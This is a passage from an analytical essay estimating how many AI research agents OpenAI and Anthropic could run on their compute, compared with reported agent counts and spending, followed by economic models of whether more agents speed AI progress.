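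The calculation behind the 22 million treats OpenAI's newer chips as GB300s, but most were probably GB200s, which have less memory. When SemiAnalysis tested eight-chip machines, the B300 served almost twice as many clients as the B200. If the gap between the GB300 and the GB200 is as large, the middle figure falls to about 12 million.

### Allocation and researcher time

OpenAI would never give its agents the whole fleet, so the next table applies the three allocations of 5% (a small internal share), 50% (all R&D compute) and 100%. It then converts agents into researcher-equivalents, based on how many tokens an agent needs to do a researcher's daily work. The low column uses 8 million, the rate least favourable to agents, and the high column uses 240,000, the most favourable. The middle column uses 2.5 million, near the centre of the range from METR's tasks. An agent that writes 30 tokens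 a second around the clock produces 2.6 million a day, so in the middle column one agent is worth about one researcher.

| Allocation | Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Agents | 94,000 | 1.1 million | 2.7 million |
| 5% | Researcher-equivalents | 30,000 | 1.1 million | 29 million |
| 50% | Agents | 940,000 | 11 million | 27 million |
| 50% | Researcher-equivalents | 300,000 | 11 million | 290 million |
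| 100% | Agents | 1.9 million | 22 million | 54 million |
| 100% | Researcher-equivalents | 610,000 | 22 million | 580 million |

Even with 5% of the fleet, the middle case gives the equivalent of over a hundred times as many researchers as the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts as employees of all the frontier laboratories. The comparison holds only for tasks that agents can do.

All of these numbers would be lower with a larger model. On SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, GB300s ran 1.2 agents per H100e with the much larger Kimi K3. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would run 2.1 million agents, and 5% of that compute would run about 105,000. This is close to the low column, which assumed a smaller model on older chips, so the low column is a better guide than the middle one if OpenAI's research agents run a model of Kimi K3's size. Even the low column may be too high, since OpenAI's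 older chips would run such a model much less efficiently than GB300s do.

### Checking the result by counting tokens

Epoch AI's token method, which doesn't rely on the benchmark, gave 15 agents per H100e. For the whole fleet, that comes to 26 million agents, less than a fifth more than the 22 million in the middle column. The method's range of 8 to 80 agents per H100e gives 14 million to 140 million.

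The close agreement is partly luck, because the token method has two errors that offset each other. It leaves out the text that agents read, which makes its count too high, but it also assumes a model that needs more computation per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes its count too low. If both errors had shifted the count in the same direction, the two answers could have been ten times apart.

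The same check works for the researcher-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers is for 480,000 H100e, and scaling it to the whole fleet gives 25 million, close to the table's 22 million. This is much weaker evidence, since both totals depend on the same estimate of how many tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks.

### Where the spread comes from

The table's estimates range from 30,000 to 580 million researcher-equivalents. That range does not include the uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet.

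| Input | Lowest value | Highest value | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | 1.25 million H100e | 2.19 million H100e | 1.7 |
| Agents served per unit of power | only H200s | only GB300s | 28 |
| Share for research agents | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| Tokens in a researcher's day | 8 million | 240,000 | 33 |

Multiplying the four factors gives a high estimate about 33,000 times the low one. Treating the errors as independent and adding their squares on a logarithmic scale reduces that ratio to about 300. The exchange rate between tokens and researchers contributes 37% of the sum of squares, the number of agents per unit of power 34%, the allocation 27%, and compute in use 1%.

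The allocation differs from the other inputs because OpenAI chooses it. For a fixed allocation, the number of agents depends almost entirely on how many the chips can serve, and an outsider could narrow the range of agent numbers considerably by learning what proportion of the chips were new. The range is calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 ran a seventh as many agents on the same chips, so not knowing the model adds about another factor of seven in uncertainty.

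### OpenAI's agents per researcher

OpenAI reports how long its agents run, but not how many it runs. It wrote that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this is 24.8 hours, at eight hours per workday. That is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

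The average may be slightly lower, because agents can run at weekends, when most researchers don't work. If OpenAI divided a full week of agent time by five human workdays, each researcher had 0.74 agents running on average. Either way, the number is higher at busy times, since researchers start most agents while they are at work.

Agent running time has grown quickly since then, though its total was below total human labour until June. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's November update, gives the latest figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or 1.9 agents running around the clock. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

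Spending grew faster than running time. The table shows the cost of the agents' inference at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI's first report, the September figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the October figures from OpenAI's update.

| Daily inference per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
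|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median researcher's spending is a poor guide to the total, because a few people account for so much of it. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile spent almost ten times as much as the median researcher. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and says its figures cover most but not all agent use.

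### What an hour of agent time costs

The spending and running-time figures together give a minimum price for an agent-hour. In August, at least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more a day, and at least another 40% used $600 or more a day, so the average was at least $940 a day. Dividing by 24.8 hours of agent time gives at least $38 an hour. The same calculation for October gives at least $71. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, an agent-hour cost about $22, including the chips on which the agents trained small models.

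These prices are far higher than the benchmark implies. At 1.2 agents per H100e and a rental price of $2 an hour, an agent uses $1.67 of chip time per hour, less than a twentieth of $38. Part of the gap must be OpenAI's profit margin. Coding agents also reread a long context at every step, and customers pay for that rereading even though caching means it takes little compute. But OpenAI's agents may use far more compute than Kimi K3 did on the benchmark, because their model is larger or they run faster.

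If half of the $38 pays for chips, one agent would take up about 9.5 H100e, and 5% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet would run about 9,000 agents instead of 105,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual proportion, so the spending data can't replace the benchmark. But they suggest that the benchmark overestimates the number of agents.

The spending figures also help to test the 5% allocation, but OpenAI published no headcount with them. If its research organisation has 2,000 people, their agents used inference worth at least $690 million a year at the August rate and $2.4 billion a year at the October rate. Those amounts are 1.4% and 4.8% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The true shares could be higher, because the average is probably well above the minimum, or lower, because list prices overstate what the chips cost. An allocation of a few per cent is therefore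 plausible for autumn 2026, although the estimate is proportional to the assumed headcount.

If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, it would have had an average of about 2,000 agents running at once in August and 3,800 in October. The August number is about a fiftieth of the 105,000 agents that 5% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 chips could run on the benchmark, and its chip fleet had probably at least doubled by August.

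### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at any one time in August is a direct count. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint both tie it to the company's most-used internal platform, so it is probably a minimum for the whole company.

Anthropic hasn't published the number of its researchers either, but its filing for a stock-market listing allows an estimate of its total staff. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the previous 12 months, and revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter of 2025 added $2 billion to $3 billion, Anthropic had between 5,300 and 5,500 employees. The estimate includes non-researchers such as salespeople and lawyers, and it may be an average over a year of rapid growth.

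With 5,400 employees, Anthropic had 5.6 agents per employee at any one time in August, and more per researcher. Running around the clock, 30,000 agents equal 90,000 of OpenAI's agent-workdays a day, or 17 per employee. OpenAI's figure for the same month was 3.1 per researcher. A fivefold difference would be surprising, though possible, between two companies with similar models and similar access to chips, especially when the Anthropic figure counts every employee. The two companies are probably measuring different things.

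OpenAI adds up running time, while Anthropic counts the agents present at a given moment, and an agent can be present without doing much. The August records of Anthropic's monitoring system imply that each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. In SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, a typical agent takes about 12 seconds to write its next step and get a tool's reply. If Anthropic's agents work at that pace when they are busy, they are busy about a seventh of the time, and the 30,000 agents are equivalent to about 4,300 working without long pauses.

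In OpenAI's unit, 4,300 agents come to 2.4 agent-workdays a day per employee, close to OpenAI's 3.1. The match is suggestive, but it depends on how Anthropic defines a decision. If one decision covers several model responses, the agents are busier than this estimate implies. The companies may also differ on whether a research agent counts as running while it spends, say, an hour waiting for a training run to finish.

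The two figures also differ in which people and agents they count. OpenAI divides by everyone in its research organisation, while Anthropic's platform may serve engineers across the whole company. OpenAI includes subagents, but the press accounts of Anthropic's count don't mention them. Some of Anthropic's agents may also run on a schedule without a researcher in charge, which would raise its count without raising the number of agents each person runs.

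### Anthropic's ceiling compared with its count

Comparing Anthropic's count with a ceiling for the same month requires adjusting for the chips, the models and the dates. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e is for December 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, this pays for an average of 1.0 to 1.4 million H100e, about the same as in December. Josh You's estimate of third-quarter spending would pay for 2.3 to 3.0 million, so a reasonable figure for August is 2.7 million.

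The chips are a larger problem because roughly half of Anthropic's power in December went to Trainium2, which the AA-AgentPerf and AgentX results used here don't include. The calculation therefore substitutes GB300s with the same total computing speed for Anthropic's chips. It also substitutes open models for Claude models, whose sizes are secret.

The table starts from the highest ceiling and makes one correction in each row.

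| Assumption | Agents | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.7 million H100e, DeepSeek V4 Pro, AA-AgentPerf's rate | 62 million | – |
| Only 5% of the chips go to research agents | 3.1 million | 20-fold |
| AgentX's rate, with longer sessions and faster agents | 1.1 million | 2.7-fold |
| A model of Kimi K3's size | 160,000 | 7-fold |
| Anthropic's count, August 2026 | 30,000 | 5.4-fold |

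The ceiling for the whole fleet is about 2,100 times the observed count, or about 900 times using the December chips without adjusting for growth. If Anthropic ran a model of Kimi K3's size, the ratio would be about 110 with every chip and 5.4 with 5% of them.

### What explains the gap

Allocation is the largest single step, a factor of 20, and has the least evidence behind it. If Anthropic gives its agents 15% of its compute, allocation explains only a factor of seven, and the unexplained gap in the last row grows from 5.4 to 16. Anthropic could easily settle this, because it evidently measures how much compute its agents' research takes. It reported that in one week of July about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D went to safety work, compared with about 6% for R&D as a whole, but it did not publish the totals.

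A larger model explains a factor of seven, and measurements support this. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on the same type of chip with the same serving software, so most of the difference between them comes from the models. Whether the factor applies to Anthropic depends on which models its agents run. The factor would be much smaller for a company that gives routine subagents a small model and keeps its largest for difficult work.

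The remaining factor of 5.4 could reflect a lack of useful work for more agents, but other explanations could account for all of it. If half of Anthropic's computing power ran agents as poorly, relative to a GB300, as the H200 did in AA-AgentPerf, the chips could run about 86,000 agents instead of 160,000, which would cut the gap to about three. If each agent took up 9.5 H100e, as OpenAI's prices might imply, 30,000 constantly active agents would need 285,000 H100e, more than a tenth of the fleet. Anthropic's count would then exceed the ceiling for a 5% share, leaving no spare capacity to explain.

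But the gap is larger than a factor of 5.4 if most of the 30,000 agents are waiting at any moment. If only 4,300 are busy, it is about 38. The unexplained part could therefore be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 40, and the ceiling alone isn't enough to determine how much of it comes from a shortage of work.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage is real. OpenAI's agent running time rose from less than one agent-workday per researcher before June to 5.7 in October. If the company's compute kept quadrupling every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it grew only about 1.7-fold over that period. Unless OpenAI later moved many chips from other work to agents, the agents can't have been using all the chips it was willing to give them in the spring. More likely, researchers found more uses for agents as the models improved.

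The pattern of use within a day also suggests that people limit how many agents run. OpenAI reports that in October most researchers ran at least four agents at once at some point, but the average over the day was 1.9. If chips were the main constraint, researchers would have good reason to queue work for the night, when customers probably use fewer of them. Agents that stop when they need an answer from a person would produce this pattern.

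At Anthropic, too, the number of agents seems to depend on the number of people directing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's assessment, which found that researchers there remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant, but also found some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. An assistant's workload grows with the number of people it assists, and Anthropic can't increase its staff nearly as fast as its compute. A developer that trusted agents to work for days without supervision could run many more of them on the same chips.

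The amount of work agents can do unsupervised depends on the task. OpenAI's update estimates that agents succeed on their own in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write code for serving models. A company could safely hand over most of the monitoring, but it has a limited number of training runs to watch. Writing code for serving models could keep many more agents busy, but people would have to check the results because three in four attempts fail.

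In an OpenAI survey of 101 members of its research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. That is far more than the few per cent of compute that agents appear to use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should run many more of them. The question was about losing all agents, including those doing the most valuable work, not about adding more. A researcher might give up that much to keep four agents and still have no useful work for a fortieth.

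## Whether more agents mean faster research

Running more agents gives a developer more research labour, but it doesn't necessarily make AI progress faster. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. Agents add research labour.
2. Research labour is what limits AI progress.
3. A developer that runs enough agents will therefore make much faster progress.

The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Under some assumptions, the chips could support that many workers. Whether progress would speed up proportionally depends on what the extra workers can do and what else research needs.

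### The strongest version of the argument

A larger workforce might speed research up only once, but in the strongest version of the argument, each speed-up leads to another. Agents discover better algorithms, which let the same chips run more agents or better ones, and those agents discover further improvements. A software intelligence explosion is progress of this kind that keeps accelerating while the number of chips stays fixed. The scenario *AI 2027* describes one that leads to superintelligence in 2027, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined the economics in a 2025 report.

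Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, which works against the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. Economists summarise the net effect with r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

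Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Those values favour an explosion, though Chan and colleagues caution that the data are limited and the models stylised. The estimates also apply only once AI does all the research, and they predict an explosion only if experiments don't hold back progress.

### Faster workers and more workers

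*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of labour acceleration. A company's AI tools give it a serial acceleration of X if it would be indifferent between keeping them and giving them up to have every employee do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Parallel acceleration is defined by the same trade, except that the company gets X times as many employees, who have similar skills and work at normal speed.

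Redwood Research considers multiplying the number of researchers much less useful than speeding them up by the same factor. Ten times as many researchers can start ten times as many projects, but each project takes as long as before, and some projects will overlap. Economic models represent this with an exponent λ, the parallelisation penalty, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.7, a developer with 100 times as many workers and 100 times as many chips would get only about 25 times as much research done.

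Agents seem clearly to be parallel labour, and copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Agents in Anthropic's trial did overlap when they all received the same instructions. But a developer can also use its chips to make each agent faster. In Dean's example, the same hardware could run about a sixth as many copies at five times the speed. With λ at 0.7, the drop in copies cuts research effort by a factor of about 3.5, while the extra speed multiplies it by five, for a net gain of about 43%. The penalty for parallel work is therefore a reason to run fewer, faster agents. The gain is smaller in practice because a faster agent still has to wait for its tests and training runs.

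Supervision also limits how much labour the agents add. Suppose that every eight hours of an agent's work takes half an hour of a person's attention. A full-time supervisor could then oversee about five agents running around the clock. The 105,000 agents that OpenAI might run on 5% of its chips would need about 20,000 supervisors, which is twice as many people as all the frontier laboratories employ. Better models need less attention, and agents can check each other's work, but an AI reviewer may miss errors that it would also make.

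The agents may also be able to do only some of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, running more agents of the same ability would finish the work they can do sooner, but wouldn't let them do harder work.

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that the contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed, though it says this estimate is very uncertain. It then had six AI models try to improve on a highly optimised record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made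 only small contributions. Claude did far better on Anthropic's small training program, which it sped up 52-fold, perhaps because nobody had already found the easy improvements. Better models may also find the harder ones.

It therefore matters a great deal whether AI improvements add agents or make them more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two in a model where research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the model, better technology lets each chip supply more AI labour and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose that people spend a fifth of their research time on such tasks and that every task has to be finished. Unlimited free agents for the other tasks would then make the work at most five times as fast. If more capable agents cut the human-only share to a tenth, the limit would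 rise to ten times.

### Experiments need chips as well

Even a developer with unlimited labour of every kind would have to test its ideas, and the tests need chips. How much this slows progress depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that spends efficiently will use σ% more compute per worker. The higher σ is, the more easily the company can swap one for the other, and if σ is zero, it needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

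The standard formula for research effort with a constant elasticity is:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, experiment compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. At σ = 0.5, the exponent on each input is −1, so the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 and research effort is 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2. At σ = 1, research effort is the square root of 100, which is 10. At σ = 2, the exponent is one half, so the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and research effort is 5.5 squared, or about 30.

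| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 2.9x | 7.5x | 17x | 512x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 266x | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, fixed experiment compute limits research effort, however many agents the developer runs. But the developer may be far from that limit. At 0.9, a hundredfold increase in labour gives three quarters of the research effort it gives at 1, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would barely slow a developer down for years. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase gives almost all the benefit.

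### What companies' past spending implies

The only direct estimates of σ for frontier AI companies come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-year observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

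They did, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. But AI models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the newest model became more expensive even as each chip-hour got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, and got −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

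| Data and method | Compute and labour | Near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model a σ of 0.89 has different implications from a σ above 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires that new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers alone would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

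The second column has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also looks doubtful for OpenAI in 2024, because Epoch AI found that most of the company's R&D compute that year went to experiments. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of the training runs completely changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were the right model.

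Believers in a software intelligence explosion reply that extra labour can improve the choice and design of experiments and get more out of small ones. Whitfill and Wu note this argument and refer readers to a summary of the dispute by Forethought's Davidson. If a researcher can predict how an idea will work in a frontier model from a test with a thousandth of the compute, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model and find that it makes no difference if the factor stays at a thousand. The reply works only if agents become better than people at predicting results at large scale from small tests.

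The evidence on that point is thin, though one of the methods Anthropic's agents found on small models barely helped Claude Sonnet 4, which is a bad sign. Someone could also measure the elasticity directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

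### Why doubling progress takes about five times the labour

Redwood Research thinks the truth is closer to an elasticity of 1, and uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI made everyone at a company four times as fast and experiment compute stayed the same, research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast. Redwood Research then assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest:

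speed of AI progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Doubling the speed of progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires labour to be about 5.3 times as fast, since 5.3^0.55 ≈ 2.5.

The answer depends heavily on labour's weight. Redwood Research considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress takes labour 3.7 times as fast at a weight of 0.7, and 21 times as fast at 0.3. Spending records suggest a weight near the lower end. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of its budget equal to that input's weight. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight in research is also a third, doubling progress takes labour about 16 times as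 fast.

The same weights reduce r. At an elasticity of 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires r times labour's weight to exceed 1. With a weight of 0.55, estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.66 to 1.05, so only the very top of the range exceeds 1.

These figures are for serial speed, and adding agents speeds up research less. Redwood Research's best guess is that AI gave Anthropic's staff a serial acceleration of only about 1.55 times around the release of Claude Mythos Preview. By Redwood's formula, that makes AI progress about 18% faster.

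### Agents and experiments share the same chips

So far experiment compute has stayed fixed while labour grew. But agents, unlike human researchers, run on chips, so every chip a developer gives to agents is one it can't use for experiments.

Let s be the share of R&D compute that goes to agents, and suppose that agents do all the research labour. Labour is then proportional to s and experiment compute to 1 − s. With an elasticity of 1, research effort is proportional to:

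s^(1−γ) × (1−s)^γ

Effort is zero if agents get no chips, because nobody is working, and also if they get every chip, because nobody can test anything. To find the best split, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero:

(1−γ) ÷ s = γ ÷ (1−s), so s = 1 − γ

The best share of R&D compute to give agents equals the weight on labour. That share is 55% at Redwood Research's weight and 30% at a weight of 0.3. To maximise research, a developer should therefore run about 30% to 55% as many agents as its R&D chips could hold, even if it has useful work for more. Small departures from the best split reduce research only slightly. With equal weights, giving agents 25% or 75% of the compute instead of 50% would lose 13% of research effort, and giving them 10% would lose 40%.

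Human researchers lower the best share, since they supply labour without using chips. If agents could fully replace them, the formula would be:

best share for agents = (1−γ) − γ × (H ÷ N)

H is the work people do, and N is the work agents would do with all the R&D compute. In the low case for OpenAI, N was about 300,000 researcher-equivalents. If H is the work of about 2,000 people and the weights are equal, agents should get nearly 50% of the R&D compute.

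OpenAI's agents appear to use a few per cent of its total compute, or perhaps 10% of what it uses for R&D. For 10% to be the best share, N would have to be only 1.25 times H, or 2,500 researchers, which is 120 times smaller than the low-case estimate of 300,000 researcher-equivalents. OpenAI could be far from the best split because it is still adapting. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, it said that internal coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. But most of the gap is more likely to exist because the 300,000 researcher-equivalents cover only some of the work, since agents can't do everything that researchers do.

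The best split also changes as agents need less compute. Suppose the best share starts at 50%, and a better model then does 100 times as much work per chip.

| Elasticity | Best share for agents afterwards | Increase in research effort at the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3x |
| 1 | 50% | 10x |
| 2 | 99% | 50x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer with abundant labour should move most of its agents' chips to experiments. Dean's forecast for 2027 has a similar shift. At an elasticity of 2, the developer should give agents almost all of its chips. If agents' share of a developer's compute fell, an outsider couldn't conclude that they were becoming less useful, because the share would also fall if agents needed much less compute and experiments were the bottleneck.

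### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up even if a developer's staff and chips stopped growing. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and by how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Historically, doubling a model's compute or algorithmic efficiency has added about 4.5 points. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must then roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

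The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the multiple is 1.55, as Redwood Research guesses, the gain is less than 3% per point.

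The 15% threshold depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If the 10-fold estimate is right and research effort has tripled each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If progress is 2.5-fold, their figure for training at frontier scale, the threshold rises to about 18%. The 100-fold growth in the share of compute used by coding agents suggests that research effort has been growing faster than threefold, which would also raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past year and a half may be too low for the latest models.

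Progress can still stall in a loop that passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two steps that use equal amounts of compute. If agents cut one step's compute to almost nothing, the process becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving until someone works on the other step. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's speed can become at most twice as fast. Agents that are best at work with a clear score would therefore cause spurts of progress that stall.

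Better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at frontier scale than at small scale. In an extreme case, a thousand agents could perfect a training method that gives no benefit until the developer has more chips. But developers have kept adding chips, so they have had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. If their number of chips stopped growing, they might find methods that don't need larger runs.

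More capable models also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on chips for further experiments, and this loosens the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower than the one through algorithms. Two of them wrote for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What developers report about their own pace

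Anthropic tests directly whether AI progress has accelerated. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its safety policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and engineers and hadn't caused a dramatic acceleration.

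The doubling test is demanding, because AI progress was already fast and the extra speed must come from AI rather than from more chips or staff. It measures results, which is an advantage over surveys and counts of agents. But a developer can see an acceleration only after the fact, in models that earlier, weaker agents helped to build. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that because of this delay, a recent jump in capability wouldn't show that the model under review speeds up research. Redwood Research replied that if weaker models had caused a jump, stronger ones should cause a bigger one.

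Anthropic also estimated in that card that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. The observed gain was fourfold, so staff would need to be about 40 times as productive. Under Redwood Research's formula, they would need to be about five times as productive. The formula gives more than a fivefold speed-up in progress for a gain of 40, though Redwood Research trusts it only up to a gain of about 30. Anthropic and Redwood Research may be measuring different things, since the survey's fourfold gain could refer to current tasks and not to everything that employees do. If Redwood Research is right, Anthropic's staff are much closer to doubling progress than Anthropic's estimate implies.

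METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised a related objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR wrote that the report's overall argument misses the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially well before AI takes over all of it. At an elasticity of 1 or more, a developer could double its pace while people still chose the projects and did many of the tasks.

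OpenAI's evidence fits both sides of the argument about bottlenecks. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of agents. More agents should have this effect if the time people spent writing code was limiting the number of experiments. But the company's compute grew a lot over the same period, so its researchers could have run more experiments without any agents. OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects. It calls compute "another gating factor" and says that chips may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

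The restrictions on Astra in August give a better hint about which input was scarce. OpenAI's researchers quickly found other work for most of the chips that Astra lost. They seem to have had a queue of experiments waiting for chips, because if labour had been the only constraint, most of those chips would probably have sat idle until somebody had time to use them.

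## What a ceiling can and cannot show about acceleration

Suppose an outsider has a good estimate of a developer's chips and calculates a ceiling of 2 million agents. The developer publishes nothing about how it uses AI in its own research. The ceiling is evidence that agents are speeding up this research only if a developer whose agents did little would probably have had a lower one.

### How far a chip estimate moves the odds

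Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true. The ratio converts the odds before the evidence into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Let hypothesis A be that the developer runs research agents on 20% of its compute, and hypothesis B that it runs them on 1%. Suppose the outsider initially thinks B is four times as likely as A, so the odds on A are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The outsider then uses the developer's electrical capacity and cloud spending to estimate its compute at about 1.7 million H100e. Neither depends much on whether the chips run agents, train models or answer customers, so if an estimate of about this size had a 30% chance under A, it also had a 30% chance under B. The likelihood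 ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

The two probabilities may differ slightly, since a developer with useful agents has an extra reason to rent chips. If they are 33% under A and 30% under B, the ratio is 1.1, and the probability of A rises from 20% to about 22%. Evidence ten times as likely under A as under B would raise it to 71%.

Turning the chip estimate into a ceiling doesn't help distinguish A from B, because the number of agents per H100e is the same under both hypotheses. At the rate measured for Kimi K3, the ceiling for the whole fleet is about 2.1 million agents either way, but the developer would be running about 420,000 agents under A and 21,000 under B. Assuming a 5% share gives a number between these, but it isn't evidence of the real share. The chip estimate doesn't give the share either, because Epoch AI estimates the compute each developer uses for R&D and inference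 together.

### Three claims about a developer's agents

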